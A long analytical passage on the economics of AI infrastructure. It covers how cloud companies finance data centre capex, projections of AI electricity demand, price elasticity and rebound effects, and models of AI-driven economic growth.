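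The results published in October fit this forecast. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost) reported in *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026) that large cloud companies had negative free cash flow, meaning that their capex exceeded their operating cash flow. A lack of demand was not the cause, since customers had ordered computing capacity into 2028.

If both trends continued, capex would grow 38% a year relative to cash flow. One year after capex equaled cash flow, the companies would need outside money for 28% of their capex. After two years they would need it for almost half, and after three for more than 60%. They would need even more to keep paying dividends.

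Raising money from outside investors usually costs a company more than using its own cash, because outsiders know less about its prospects and want compensation for the risk. Econbrowser's *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* illustrates this with a standard diagram in which the cost of finance is flat while a company spends its own cash and rises once it needs outside money. Until 2026 the large cloud companies were on the flat part of the curve, spending their own cash.

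They can raise the money in several ways. Alphabet sold $85 billion of shares, and Amazon has sold bonds. Companies also lease sites from developers or move a project into a separate company that borrows against future rent. The bank Morgan Stanley estimates that outside capital will provide more than half of the $2.9 trillion needed between 2025 and 2028, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft. About 40% of the total would be debt, mostly from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies.

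Some assets carry more debt than that average. The cloud companies mostly use their own money for chips, while outside lenders finance buildings and power equipment. Debt can therefore cover 70% to 80% of the cost of a building even when the cloud company that rents it has little debt. If demand for AI is lower than expected, the owner may struggle to find another tenant at the same rent.

Observers disagree about whether finance is already holding back construction. In May 2026, The Information described capital, not computing hardware, as the main bottleneck. It reported a McKinsey projection that data centre demand could reach 156 GW by 2030, which could require nearly $7 trillion.

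Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for the near term by examining Anthropic. When the company announced a $50 billion programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI still traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the programme. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips and about $15.2 billion for five data centres.

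The chip loan works in four steps:

1. A company set up for this purpose borrows from investors in about 16 stages as the chips arrive.
2. It buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. It uses Anthropic's payments to pay interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, which benefits commercially when customers install more TPUs, covers remaining losses on most of the debt.

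Broadcom's guarantee covers $30 billion of the loan, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion in losses. The largest guaranteed part, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. Some of the difference is because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first.

Even the higher rate would add little to the cost of computing. For chips that last five years, moving from 5.75% to 8.5% raises the yearly cost by about 8%, calculated with the capital recovery factor, because most of each payment repays the price of the chips. Higher interest rates would therefore slow the build-out less than a refusal to lend would.

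Lenders are more willing to finance equipment that pays for itself quickly. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs $4.5 million to install and $0.2 million a year to run, while cloud companies charge $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for an equivalent rack. At those rates, a rack that is always rented out pays for itself in less than a year. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because large customers negotiate discounts and newer racks cost more. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, a rack and its share of the building cost about $7 million, which takes eight to thirteen months to recover at the listed rents.

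Anthropic is a favourable case, however, because few borrowers grow as fast. Its annualised revenue grew roughly fivefold in the first five months of 2026, to over $47 billion. The example is more convincing because lenders committed much of the money before that jump, but they relied heavily on Broadcom and on Google, which provided similar guarantees for the data centres.

Such guarantees may be hard to expand. Broadcom and its financial partners want to support more than 20 GW of AI hardware through 2028. On the terms of the first loan, 20 GW would require up to $690 billion of debt, with Broadcom guaranteeing as much as $580 billion. The amount at risk at any one time would be lower because the loans would start on different dates and borrowers would repay them gradually. Still, investors would eventually have to consider whether Broadcom could honour all its guarantees if several AI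 companies failed together.

The American railway boom of the 1870s shows how quickly lenders can withdraw. The railways depended on European capital, and the war that broke out between France and Prussia in 1870 disrupted European markets for two years (Fortune, 2026). Political scandals had also damaged the industry's reputation. The Rothschild bank would underwrite American railway bonds only with a US government guarantee, which Congress would never have approved. The financier Jay Cooke was trying to raise money for a railway in these conditions, and his bank's failure in 1873 helped start a financial crisis. The trouble began with a shortage of willing lenders, when railway spending was only a few percent of GDP.

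Finance is therefore unlikely to stop the largest companies from expanding in 2027, given the loans that lenders have already agreed to. It could become a limit soon afterwards if capex keeps growing three times as fast as cash flow. The timing depends on AI revenue and investors' confidence, and the limit could come well before AI spending reaches 10% of GWP.

### What would a ceiling on the share limit?

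A ceiling on AI's share of GWP would limit how fast spending could grow, but it would not set a maximum for computing capacity. If the share stopped rising at 3%, spending would grow with GWP, at about 5% a year. If chips also continued to become 30% more cost-effective each year, the capacity companies bought would still grow by about 37% a year.

Growth in total computing capacity would slow gradually. If capacity had tripled in the year before the ceiling took effect, it would grow about 1.9-fold in the next year, 1.65-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, ignoring retirements. Over the three years it would grow almost fivefold, compared with 27-fold if it had kept tripling. Growth would eventually settle at about 37% a year.

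Nobody knows the maximum share of gross world product (GWP) that can go into computing, but when spending grows quickly, this uncertainty has little effect on when growth must slow. If spending grows by 70% a year from 1% of GWP, it reaches 3% in 2.3 years and 10% in 4.8 years. A limit of 10% rather than 3% therefore delays the slowdown by only two and a half years.

The share also need not fall when the build-out ends. Replacing equipment and buildings to keep Van Nieuwerburgh's 183 GW in operation would cost about $1.1 trillion a year if prices per gigawatt stayed the same and computing equipment lasted five years. If US GDP grew by 5% a year, that would be about 2.7% of GDP in 2032, a larger share than railways averaged during their boom.

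## Which assumptions about efficiency, demand and prices change a projection most?

The growth rate of computing capacity changes a projection more than any other input. If AI's power demand keeps growing as fast as chip sales since 2022 imply, it will equal the world's present electricity use in 2031. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030. At that rate, it would reach the same level in 2047. Both projections assume similar gains in chip efficiency, so nearly all of the 16-year gap comes from different assumptions about how much hardware people will buy.

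How much AI people buy depends on its price and on what they can do with it. Nobody has measured these two effects separately for the whole market.

### One projection with different inputs

The projection starts from 30 GW, the full-load power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Suppose computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold. Power then grows by a factor of 3.3 ÷ 1.4 = 2.36 a year. The world's average electricity use, 3,300 GW, is 110 times the starting value, so the time needed is

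years = ln(110) ÷ ln(2.36) = 5.5

Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others, except the last, which replaces the growth rate of power directly.

| Assumption changed | Yearly growth in power | Years to match world electricity use | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4-fold | 5.5 | 2031 |
| Capacity grows 4.1-fold a year | 2.9-fold | 4.4 | 2030 |
| Capacity grows 2.5-fold a year | 1.8-fold | 8.1 | 2034 |
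| Capacity grows 1.6-fold a year | 1.14-fold | 35 | 2061 |
| Efficiency improves by 20% a year | 2.8-fold | 4.6 | 2030 |
| Efficiency improves by 60% a year | 2.1-fold | 6.5 | 2032 |
| AI starts from 15 GW | 2.4-fold | 6.3 | 2032 |
| World electricity use grows by 3% a year | 2.4-fold | 5.7 | 2031 |
| Power grows at the IEA's rate for AI-focused sites | 1.25-fold | 21 | 2047 |

The starting point of 30 GW has little effect on the date. It is a maximum that includes chips still in warehouses, but halving it delays the date by only about ten months. Assuming that the world's electricity use grows by 3% a year, the IEA's figure for 2025, adds less than three months.

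Efficiency matters somewhat more, but the evidence for its growth rate is fairly consistent. According to Epoch AI, the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since 2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven. Power therefore grew 2.3-fold a year and computing capacity 3.3-fold, so computing capacity per watt rose by about 43% a year. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled each year while its power tripled, which implies about 33%. The IEA gives 30% to 40% a year for leading AI chips over the past decade and adds that the gains are gradually slowing. The stock of chips as a whole improved by only about 20% in 2025, because old chips stay in service. Using 20% would bring the date forward by ten months.

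The range for capacity is much wider. The 2.5-fold rate is Epoch AI's estimate of growth in quarterly additions since 2024, and using it delays the date by more than two and a half years. The 1.6-fold rate comes from *GenAI's Impact on Computing Power* (Azhar, Candelon and colleagues, 2024), which estimated that the world's total computing power had grown by about 60% a year since the 1970s. The paper multiplied the number of devices by their average speed, using mainframes and minicomputers for 1971 and PCs, phones and servers for 2023. If growth in AI computing slowed to that pace, its power demand would take 35 years to reach 3,300 GW.

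The same input explains the IEA's lower forecast. Tripling in five years means growing 25% a year. If chips become 40% more efficient each year, that requires AI computing capacity to grow about 1.7-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold in the first row. Efficiency could not plausibly explain the difference, because chips would have to become 2.6 times as efficient every year. In the IEA's Base Case, additions of AI servers rise from about 10 GW in 2025 to 20 GW in 2030. If the computing capacity added each year instead kept growing 2.5-fold annually, and chips became 40% more efficient each year, additions would reach about 180 GW in 2030.

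All the rows also assume that growth stays constant, which is probably the least realistic assumption. Growth of 2.36-fold in the first year is 1.24 doublings of power. If the number of doublings then fell by a tenth each year, the date would be two years later, in 2033. If it fell by a third each year, AI's power use would level off at about 390 GW, which is 13 times its starting level and 12% of the world's present electricity use.

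The cost of new capacity makes some slowdown very likely. In the last year before reaching 3,300 GW, the first projection adds 1,900 GW. At $41 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $78 trillion, or two-thirds of 2025 gross world product (GWP). By early 2029, yearly additions would cost a tenth of 2025 GWP. The projected growth could continue much past that point only if AI became far cheaper per gigawatt or made the economy far larger.

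### How demand depends on price

A simple way to describe demand is to assume that a given percentage fall in price always has the same proportional effect on the quantity people buy:

quantity = A × price^(−ε)

spending = price × quantity = A × price^(1−ε)

energy = quantity ÷ efficiency

Here ε is the price elasticity of demand, and A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as incomes, the number of users and the range of tasks AI can do. The quantity can be measured in FLOP, tokens or completed tasks, as long as price and efficiency use the same unit.

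Suppose the price falls tenfold and A stays the same. The table shows the factor by which each amount changes.

| ε | Quantity | Spending | Energy, if each unit needs a tenth as much | Energy, if each unit needs a fifth as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 |

With an elasticity (ε) of 1, people respond to a tenfold price cut by buying ten times as much, so spending doesn't change. Spending falls if ε is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Energy use changes in proportion to spending only if energy per unit falls as fast as the price. In the last column, energy per unit falls more slowly than the price, so total energy use rises whenever ε exceeds 0.7.

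AI sellers can cut prices without saving energy. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) separates cost reductions that lower the energy used per token from those that lower only the dollar price. Its mid-range figure is 0.0005 watt-hours per output token, so a million tokens take 0.5 kWh, or about 5 cents of electricity at 10 cents per kWh. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that software developers paid an average of about $2 to $4 per million output tokens in 2025. Electricity was therefore 1% to 3% of the price, and a seller could halve the price by accepting a lower profit, without using less energy.

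By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that chips become about 30% more cost-effective and up to 40% more energy-efficient each year. At those rates, cheaper hardware would raise energy use only if ε were above about 1.3.

Falling hardware prices also account for only a small part of recent growth. A 30% yearly gain in price-performance would increase capacity 3.3-fold a year by itself only if the elasticity ε were about 4.6, far higher than any direct estimate for AI services. If ε is 1, cheaper hardware accounts for 1.3-fold growth a year and the other influences in A for 2.5-fold. A projection therefore depends more on whether people keep finding new uses for AI than on the exact value of ε.

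### What does past spending show?

US spending on computing infrastructure stayed at about 0.7% of GDP from 2015 to 2022, while the price of computing kept falling. The share then rose to 1.5% by early 2026. This record is consistent with different values of the price elasticity of demand, because incomes, uses and quality were also changing. If those had stayed constant, the steady share would suggest an elasticity of 1, and the later rise an elasticity above 1.

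Suppose price-performance improved by 30% a year between 2015 and 2022 and the true elasticity was 0.7. Cheaper hardware alone would have cut computing's share of GDP by about 42%. If new uses such as cloud software and video streaming also raised demand by 8% a year relative to GDP, the share would have stayed roughly constant. An elasticity of 1 with no new uses would have given the same result, so spending data can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

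The rise after 2022 is just as ambiguous. If lower hardware prices had caused all of it, the elasticity would have to be about 1.9. But A changed after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, because companies began buying chips for work that hardly anyone had wanted to do before.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) examines OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many companies. Volume there grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, almost 14,000-fold. The average price paid fell by 17% a year, so ε would be about 19 if price explained all the growth. The quality-adjusted price fell by 71% a year, which would make ε about 2.9. Neither number is a real elasticity, since most of the growth came from new customers, better models and new kinds of software. The choice of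 price measure also changes the result about sixfold.

### How fast is AI getting cheaper?

Published rates of price decline range from 17% to several hundredfold a year because they measure different things. The fastest rates come from tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed level of ability. Using that method, Demirer and colleagues found that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* reports a fall of around 90% in the first 16 months. Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

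| What the price refers to | Fall per year |
|---|---|
| A fixed level of performance, cheapest model (Epoch AI) | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| GPT-4's level, over two years (Demirer and colleagues) | about 32-fold |
| GPT-4's level, first 16 months (Toulouse School of Economics) | about 5.6-fold |
| All paid models, adjusted for quality and weighted by use (Zhang and colleagues) | 3.4-fold |
| Average price that developers paid (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.2-fold |

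The cheapest model at a given level of ability may have few users, and it may do well on benchmarks without being as useful as its rivals. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave more weight to heavily used models, and adjusted for speed and other features as well as ability. They found that prices fell much more slowly, but still halved every seven months.

AI gets cheaper mainly when a company releases a new model that offers more ability for the same money. Many customers then switch to it and keep paying about the same price per token. Demirer and colleagues likewise found that the average price stayed fairly flat while the price of a fixed level of ability fell sharply. Almost none of the decline comes from companies cutting the price of an existing model. In Zhang and colleagues' data, list prices changed in only 3.5% of weekly observations, and the prices of heavily used models rose as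 often as they fell.

Customers are no longer buying GPT-4-level answers, so a projection that multiplies the latest growth in tokens by the fall in energy for an answer of that level would wrongly show AI's electricity use shrinking.

### Direct estimates of the elasticity

A better method is to compare buyers who face different prices for the same thing. Several companies often offer the same openly available model at different prices. Demirer and colleagues used about 32,500 daily observations of such offers on OpenRouter to estimate how many tokens each company sold at each price.

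A simple comparison across all offers gave an elasticity of 0.55. This was probably too low, because better models cost more and also attract more customers. Comparing different hosts of the same model removed that problem and raised the estimate to 1.08. Also controlling for each host's lasting advantages and for daily changes in a model's popularity gave 1.11.

The elasticity of 1.11 is for a single host. Demirer and colleagues conclude that demand across the whole market is considerably less elastic in the short run, and that lower prices are unlikely to raise total spending in that period. When one host cuts its price, some of its new customers come from other hosts of the same model, so total use rises by less than that host's use. Part of the response is also automatic, because OpenRouter's software sends requests to cheaper hosts unless customers choose a host themselves.

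Zhang and colleagues found an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model version. They tried to use DeepSeek's January 2025 release of models at around a tenth of competitors' prices as a natural experiment, but this failed because the competitors barely changed their prices. The same method gave similar results for other eight-week periods, so the estimate mostly reflects expensive models generally selling less. If expensive models have advantages that the data leave out, the true elasticity is higher.

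A price elasticity of demand below 1 for a single product is also open to doubt because the company could raise its price, sell less and earn more revenue at lower cost. Sellers may be keeping prices low to attract customers, as the Toulouse School of Economics article suggests, but the estimate could also be too low.

Neither study measures long-run demand for AI as a whole. A company that sees prices fall may take a year to redesign its work around AI, and a comparison of daily prices cannot detect that. Demirer and colleagues accept that yearly price falls could have much larger effects than daily ones. Some theoretical work, such as *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), instead assumes that ε is above 1 for running AI models because lower prices make new applications worthwhile. This is plausible for the long run, but the paper does not measure it.

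### Does efficiency reduce energy use?

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Economists now call the extra use caused by efficiency a rebound, and measure it as the share of the expected saving that is lost. If a change should save 100 TWh but saves only 70, the rebound is 30%. At 100% there is no saving, and above 100% total use rises, which is called backfire. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites simulations of whole economies with rebounds of 30% in the short run and 50% in the long run, and a Spanish study that found 87%.

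The size of the rebound depends on how much an improvement lowers the price of computing. Software that halves the number of operations per task halves both the chip time and the electricity, so the cost per task falls by about half. If prices fall by the same proportion and the elasticity ε is 1, people do twice as many tasks and the rebound is 100%. A chip that uses half the electricity but costs the same to buy lowers the cost of computing by only about 5%, because electricity is about a tenth of the yearly cost of an AI data centre. With the same elasticity, people use about 5% more computation, and total energy use still falls by about 47%.

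The second result changes if a data centre has a fixed power supply and a queue of customers. Its owner can then use the saved power to run twice as many chips, and total electricity use stays the same whatever the elasticity. Many AI companies are now in roughly this position, so more efficient chips will probably increase their output more than they reduce their electricity use.

#### Falling energy per task, rising energy in total

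Energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, according to the IEA. Google reported a 33-fold reduction for its median text prompt in the year to May 2025. Chip efficiency improves by 30% to 40% a year, which is too little to explain most of these reductions. Research cited by the IEA shows that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Together, these two improvements cut energy per task just under fourfold a year. The rest of Google's reduction must have come from other changes, such as smaller models, busier servers and handling many requests at once.

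Companies' figures also depend on what they include. Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Google's figure is for the median prompt, so it would hardly change if a small minority of users started doing much more demanding work.

A small share of tasks can account for most of the energy used. The IEA estimates that the chips running an openly available model with 70 billion parameters use about 0.05 watt-hours to generate a simple text, compared with about 50 watt-hours for a reasoning agent's task of four to six calls. If only 1% of tasks changed from simple text to agent tasks like these, average energy per task would rise elevenfold, enough to cancel a tenfold efficiency gain in a year. These are indicative figures for one model under test conditions, and companies that run agents commercially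 can probably use less energy per task.

Total use has kept rising. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, while the main AI companies reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue. If energy per task fell tenfold, 50% more energy would be enough for 15 times as many of the same tasks. Much of the increase presumably went to harder tasks instead.

#### Is this a case of backfire?

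Rising energy use alongside rising efficiency doesn't prove that efficiency gains increased energy use. AI models were also becoming more capable, and people would have used them more even at constant prices. Measuring the rebound effect requires knowing how much energy AI would have used without the efficiency gains. Multiplying today's usage by 2023's energy per task would give far too high an estimate, because nobody would have paid for most of today's uses at 2023's prices.

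*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that rebound will be strong because cheaper computation leads to larger models and more intensive use, and because reasoning models have no natural point at which users have had enough. It treats elastic demand as a condition for rebound, but any increase in demand in response to a lower price produces some rebound, and only backfire requires elastic demand.

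For ordinary computing, at least, efficiency gains offset most of the growth in demand between 2015 and 2022. Data centre workloads rose by 340% while energy use rose by only 20% to 70%, according to *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026), so energy per workload fell by a factor of 2.6 to 3.7. Companies cannot repeat some of those savings.

Whether AI behaves differently depends largely on how much people want from it. Demand for text that people read has a clear limit. Kauf (2026), in *Powering the Digital Economy*, calculates that the electricity data centres use today could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. This limit doesn't apply to agents, because they can work unattended for hours and other software can use their output. The value of their results and the cost of checking them limit their use instead. A strong rebound is therefore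 much more likely for agents than for chatbots, and most of the growth in electricity use that the IEA forecasts depends on new uses such as agents.

Some forecasts leave out the rebound. In the IEA's High Efficiency Case, demand is the same as in the Base Case, and better efficiency lowers electricity use in 2035 from about 1,200 to 970 TWh. If the improvements came mainly from software and prices fell in proportion, an elasticity of 0.5 would raise the 970 TWh to about 1,080, and an elasticity of 1 would eliminate the whole saving.

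### Why did chip rents rise in 2026?

Prices for renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Rental prices for existing chips normally fall as better ones arrive. Epoch AI attributes the rise to tight supply, most likely caused by rapid growth at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The demand formula gives a rough estimate of the shortage. If supply was fixed in the short run and ε was 1, a 30% price rise means customers wanted 30% more chip time at the old price than was available. If ε was 0.7, they wanted about 20% more. Because supply was growing quickly, demand must have been growing even faster.

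One large deal shows how much a buyer will pay for scarce capacity. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Dividing the whole sum by Colossus 1's capacity alone gives $5.70 per H100-hour, so the true rate is lower because the deal also includes part of Colossus 2. The training-run costs given earlier imply that an H100-hour costs about $1.60 to provide. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

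The shortage raises doubts about predictions of ample computing capacity. In 2024, Azhar and colleagues modelled what they considered very strong demand. They assumed that 20% of small firms and 30% of large ones would make substantial use of generative AI by 2028, with one automated workflow per employee each day. Running AI models to meet this demand would still need only about 34% of the AI computing capacity in data centres, so they thought a lasting shortage was unlikely. The price rise in 2026 shows that demand can outgrow supply for a time even when chip sales are more than doubling each year, but it does not refute a forecast for 2028, since suppliers are expanding.

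When chips are in short supply, rising rents can hold back use even while chips continue to improve. Users pay the rental price, and during a shortage the owners of chips keep the benefit of cheaper hardware. High rents also encourage companies to build more data centres, so a price rise that limits use this year supports faster growth later.

### Why is the amount of computation a poor guide to its value?

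If the price of computation falls a thousandfold and ε is 1, people buy a thousand times as much and spend the same amount. A company that spent $1 million a year still spends $1 million. At the old price, its new computation would cost $1 billion, which the company would never have paid, because it uses the extra computation for tasks that were not worth doing at that price.

Spending alone does not measure the full benefit to buyers, however. With this demand curve, economists calculate buyers' gain as spending multiplied by the natural logarithm of the factor by which the price falls. For a thousandfold fall, the company gains $1 million × ln(1,000), or about $6.9 million a year, which is far less than a thousand times its original spending.

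The same computation can also become less valuable over time. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading AI model loses half its share of revenue within about twelve weeks of its launch period, and 96% within a year, mainly because rivals release better models. A count of the tokens it produces doesn't measure this loss of value.

Applying current prices to future quantities can make a feasible projection look impossible. At $25,000 per H100-equivalent, a thousand times the AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025 would cost $500 trillion, more than four times gross world product. If price-performance kept improving by 30% a year, the same capacity would cost $500 billion after about 26 years.

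Physics limits how far the electricity needed for each operation can fall. For present chip technology, that limit is probably about 200-fold below the H100. A thousandfold increase in computation would then still need at least five times as much electricity, however cheap chips became.

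## Could faster economic growth or new energy sources raise the limits?

If AI took over most human work, the world economy could grow fast enough to pay for far more computing than it can today. Electricity supply would expand more slowly, because even its fastest recorded growth is well below the recent growth of AI's power demand. Waste heat eventually limits energy use on Earth, whatever the source.

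A rough upper bound for computing on Earth is 8 × 10³⁵ FLOP a year, assuming solar farms on a tenth of all land and the most efficient chips that present technology probably allows. That is a little over a million times what all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could perform in a year at full speed.

### How computing and growth can feed each other

Computers help to produce output, and output pays for more computers. Two equations describe the loop:

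output = B × Qᵅ

yearly change in capacity = s × p × output − δ × Q

Q is computing capacity, s is the share of output invested in it, p is price-performance and δ is the fraction of capacity that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. B stands for everything else that affects output. The exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when computing capacity rises by 1%.

Suppose first that B and p are constant. If α is below 1, doubling capacity less than doubles output, so replacing old machines eventually takes the whole computing budget and growth stops. If α is exactly 1, capacity and output grow at a steady rate of s × p × B − δ. If α is above 1, growth keeps accelerating.

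In reality price-performance improves, at some rate h, and B grows at a rate n. When α is below 1, output growth then settles at

long-run growth of output = (n + αh) ÷ (1 − α)

The table uses a 30% yearly gain in price-performance and 2.5% growth from everything else.

| α | Long-run growth of output | Long-run growth of computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.8% a year | 34% a year |
| 0.1 | 5.8% | 38% |
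| 0.3 | 16% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 78% |
| 1 | keeps accelerating | keeps accelerating |

The investment share s does not appear in the formula, so investing more speeds up growth for a while, but the economy then returns to the same long-run rate. Growth also depends on chips continuing to improve. With α at 0.3, growth would fall from 16% to under 4% if their price-performance stopped rising.

α is probably low today, near the top of the table. In a competitive economy, an input's α roughly equals its share of income, and AI capex is still less than 1% of GWP. Forecasts of very rapid growth therefore assume that α will rise much higher as computers take over more work.

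### Will computers replace other inputs?

Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) showed that the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital, such as computers and software. The elasticity measures how readily producers switch between them when their relative costs change. If it is above 1, computing takes a growing share of costs as it gets cheaper, and α moves towards 1. But if it is below 1, computing's share shrinks towards zero and output per person eventually stops growing, however good computers become.

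In one simulation, Nordhaus set the elasticity at 1.25, held the number of workers constant and let capital become 10% more productive each year. Growth looked ordinary for decades, then became explosive after about 70 years. Wages rose rapidly too, although almost all income went to the owners of capital.

He then looked for signs of this process in US data, mostly up to 2014 or 2015:

| Sign of approaching rapid growth | Result |
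|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
| Accelerating productivity | No |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Yes |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information capital becoming a larger share of all capital | Yes |
| Hidden productivity gains in other industries | No |

Even the signs that pointed toward faster growth were weak. Capital's share of income had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that pace it would reach 80% in about 2100. In the simulation, growth passed 20% a year when capital's share reached that level. The trend in information capital implied an even later date.

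These extrapolations are poor evidence about the next two decades because the data end before the AI boom and because the trends in Nordhaus's simulation bend sharply upwards late in the process. The indicators are still useful, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses the same six.

### Models in which AI can do all the work

*GATE* (2025) describes an Epoch AI model that simulates the whole feedback loop between AI investment and economic output. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase the computation available for AI. Larger training runs let AI do more kinds of task, and the remaining computation runs "digital workers" that perform them. This raises output, some of which pays for more chips.

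Several factors slow growth in the model. Hardware loses 30% of its capacity a year, rapid expansion raises the cost of each additional chip, and chips improve more slowly as they approach their physical limits. Tasks are also complements, so a shortage of one makes the others less useful.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) nevertheless reports that the economy can grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI that can do about 50% to 70% of tasks. Growth still reached 12% with AI doing 40% of tasks in a version of the model where investors are uncertain, AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers cannot change jobs.

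The default run has the economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. It also calls for $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025, about 60 times the capital spending of the five largest cloud companies that year. Potlogea and Ho suggest the world may be investing too little, but admit they cannot fully explain the gap.

Energy supply is part of the explanation. If half of the $25 trillion had gone into data centres at $41 billion per gigawatt, they would have needed about 300 GW of new power in a single year, compared with about 16 GW for the chips sold in 2025. GATE includes a distant limit on waste heat but does not model power stations or grid connections, and the paper names electricity as a priority for later versions. The model also leaves out the robots that AI would need for physical work. In its launch announcement, Epoch AI (2025) advised against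 reading the results as precise predictions.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks where such an economy would end up. He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work with some finite amount of computation, and that computing capacity grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if it has to expand for the economy to keep growing, as with producing food or energy, and supplementary if the economy can keep growing without more of it, which might be true of live performance or hospitality.

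Restrepo proves that computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people. Output then becomes

output = A × (computing capacity + computing equivalent of human labour) + a bounded contribution from supplementary work

so in the long run it grows at the same rate as computing capacity. This corresponds to α = 1 in the simple model. If AI also does scientific research, output grows faster than computing capacity, because some of the computation improves the productivity of the rest.

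Restrepo concludes that automated science need not cause an explosion of growth. But he takes the growth rate of computing capacity as given, so his result describes how a given supply of computing affects growth, not how fast that supply could expand. If economic output were instead used to buy computers, as in the simple model, automated science would push α above 1 and growth would accelerate until some physical input ran short.

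The expansion also has to generate enough output to fund itself. With 30% yearly depreciation and 20% of output invested in computing, capacity grows in the α = 1 case only if each dollar of hardware adds more than $1.50 to yearly output.

### Tasks that hold growth back

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that materials, space and energy may still limit growth after AI has replaced human labour. They also doubt that computing capacity will keep growing at its past rate. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell 48% a year in 1994–2004 but only 8% a year in 2008–2013, although chips built for parallel work kept improving for longer. Even where AI can do a task, it might cost more than a person. They cite an estimate that, for many computer vision tasks, human workers would remain cheaper for decades even if automation costs halved every year.

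In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) studied how much automation has contributed to US growth since 1950 and used the results to project future growth. They treat tasks as "weak links", meaning that total output cannot rise much above what the scarcest task allows, even if machines do everything else in unlimited quantities.

Under GATE's default setting, unlimited AI labour for half of all tasks would raise the economy's total labour input 2.9-fold if the displaced workers stopped working, and 5.8-fold if they all moved to the remaining tasks. If a 1% rise in labour input raises output by 0.6%, the larger gain would nearly triple output. That is growth of about 23% a year if spread over five years, or about 2% a year if spread over 50.

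The speed of automation therefore explains much of the disagreement. In GATE, computation can automate a large share of tasks within years. Jones and Tonetti base the speed on historical data and find that growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they instead assume that the whole economy changes as fast as the computer industry has, growth eventually becomes explosive and incomes become infinite around 2060. The model produces this impossible result because its equations include no physical limit.

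Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth in that faster scenario reaches 13% by 2040, but argues that the figure should be at least 30% because automation will come earlier. Growth projections also depend on how autonomous AI is assumed to be. In simulations by RAND, yearly GDP growth averages 3.8 percentage points higher when AI fully replaces workers than when it only assists them.

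| Source | Main assumption | Yearly growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| Potlogea and Ho, default | AI can do 30% of tasks | over 20% |
| Potlogea and Ho, with added obstacles | AI can do 40% of tasks | 12% |
| Jones and Tonetti | Automation continues at its historical pace | 2.5% by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, as reported by Bayesian Investor | Every industry changes like computing | 13% by 2040 |
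| RAND | AI replaces workers instead of assisting them | 3.8 points higher |

Even very fast economic growth would only slightly delay the limit on AI spending. If GWP grew by 20% a year instead of 5%, AI capex growing by 70% a year would take 6.6 years instead of 4.8 to rise from 1% to 10% of GWP. Only a feedback loop that made output grow almost as fast as spending would remove the limit.

### Why does the IEA expect so little extra energy demand?

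The IEA estimates that AI-driven economic growth could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4% compared with a world without this growth. That is about 7 to 26 EJ, based on the 2025 total of 655 EJ. AI could also save more than 13 EJ by 2035 through known uses such as running factories more efficiently, if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. The net effect could be close to zero.

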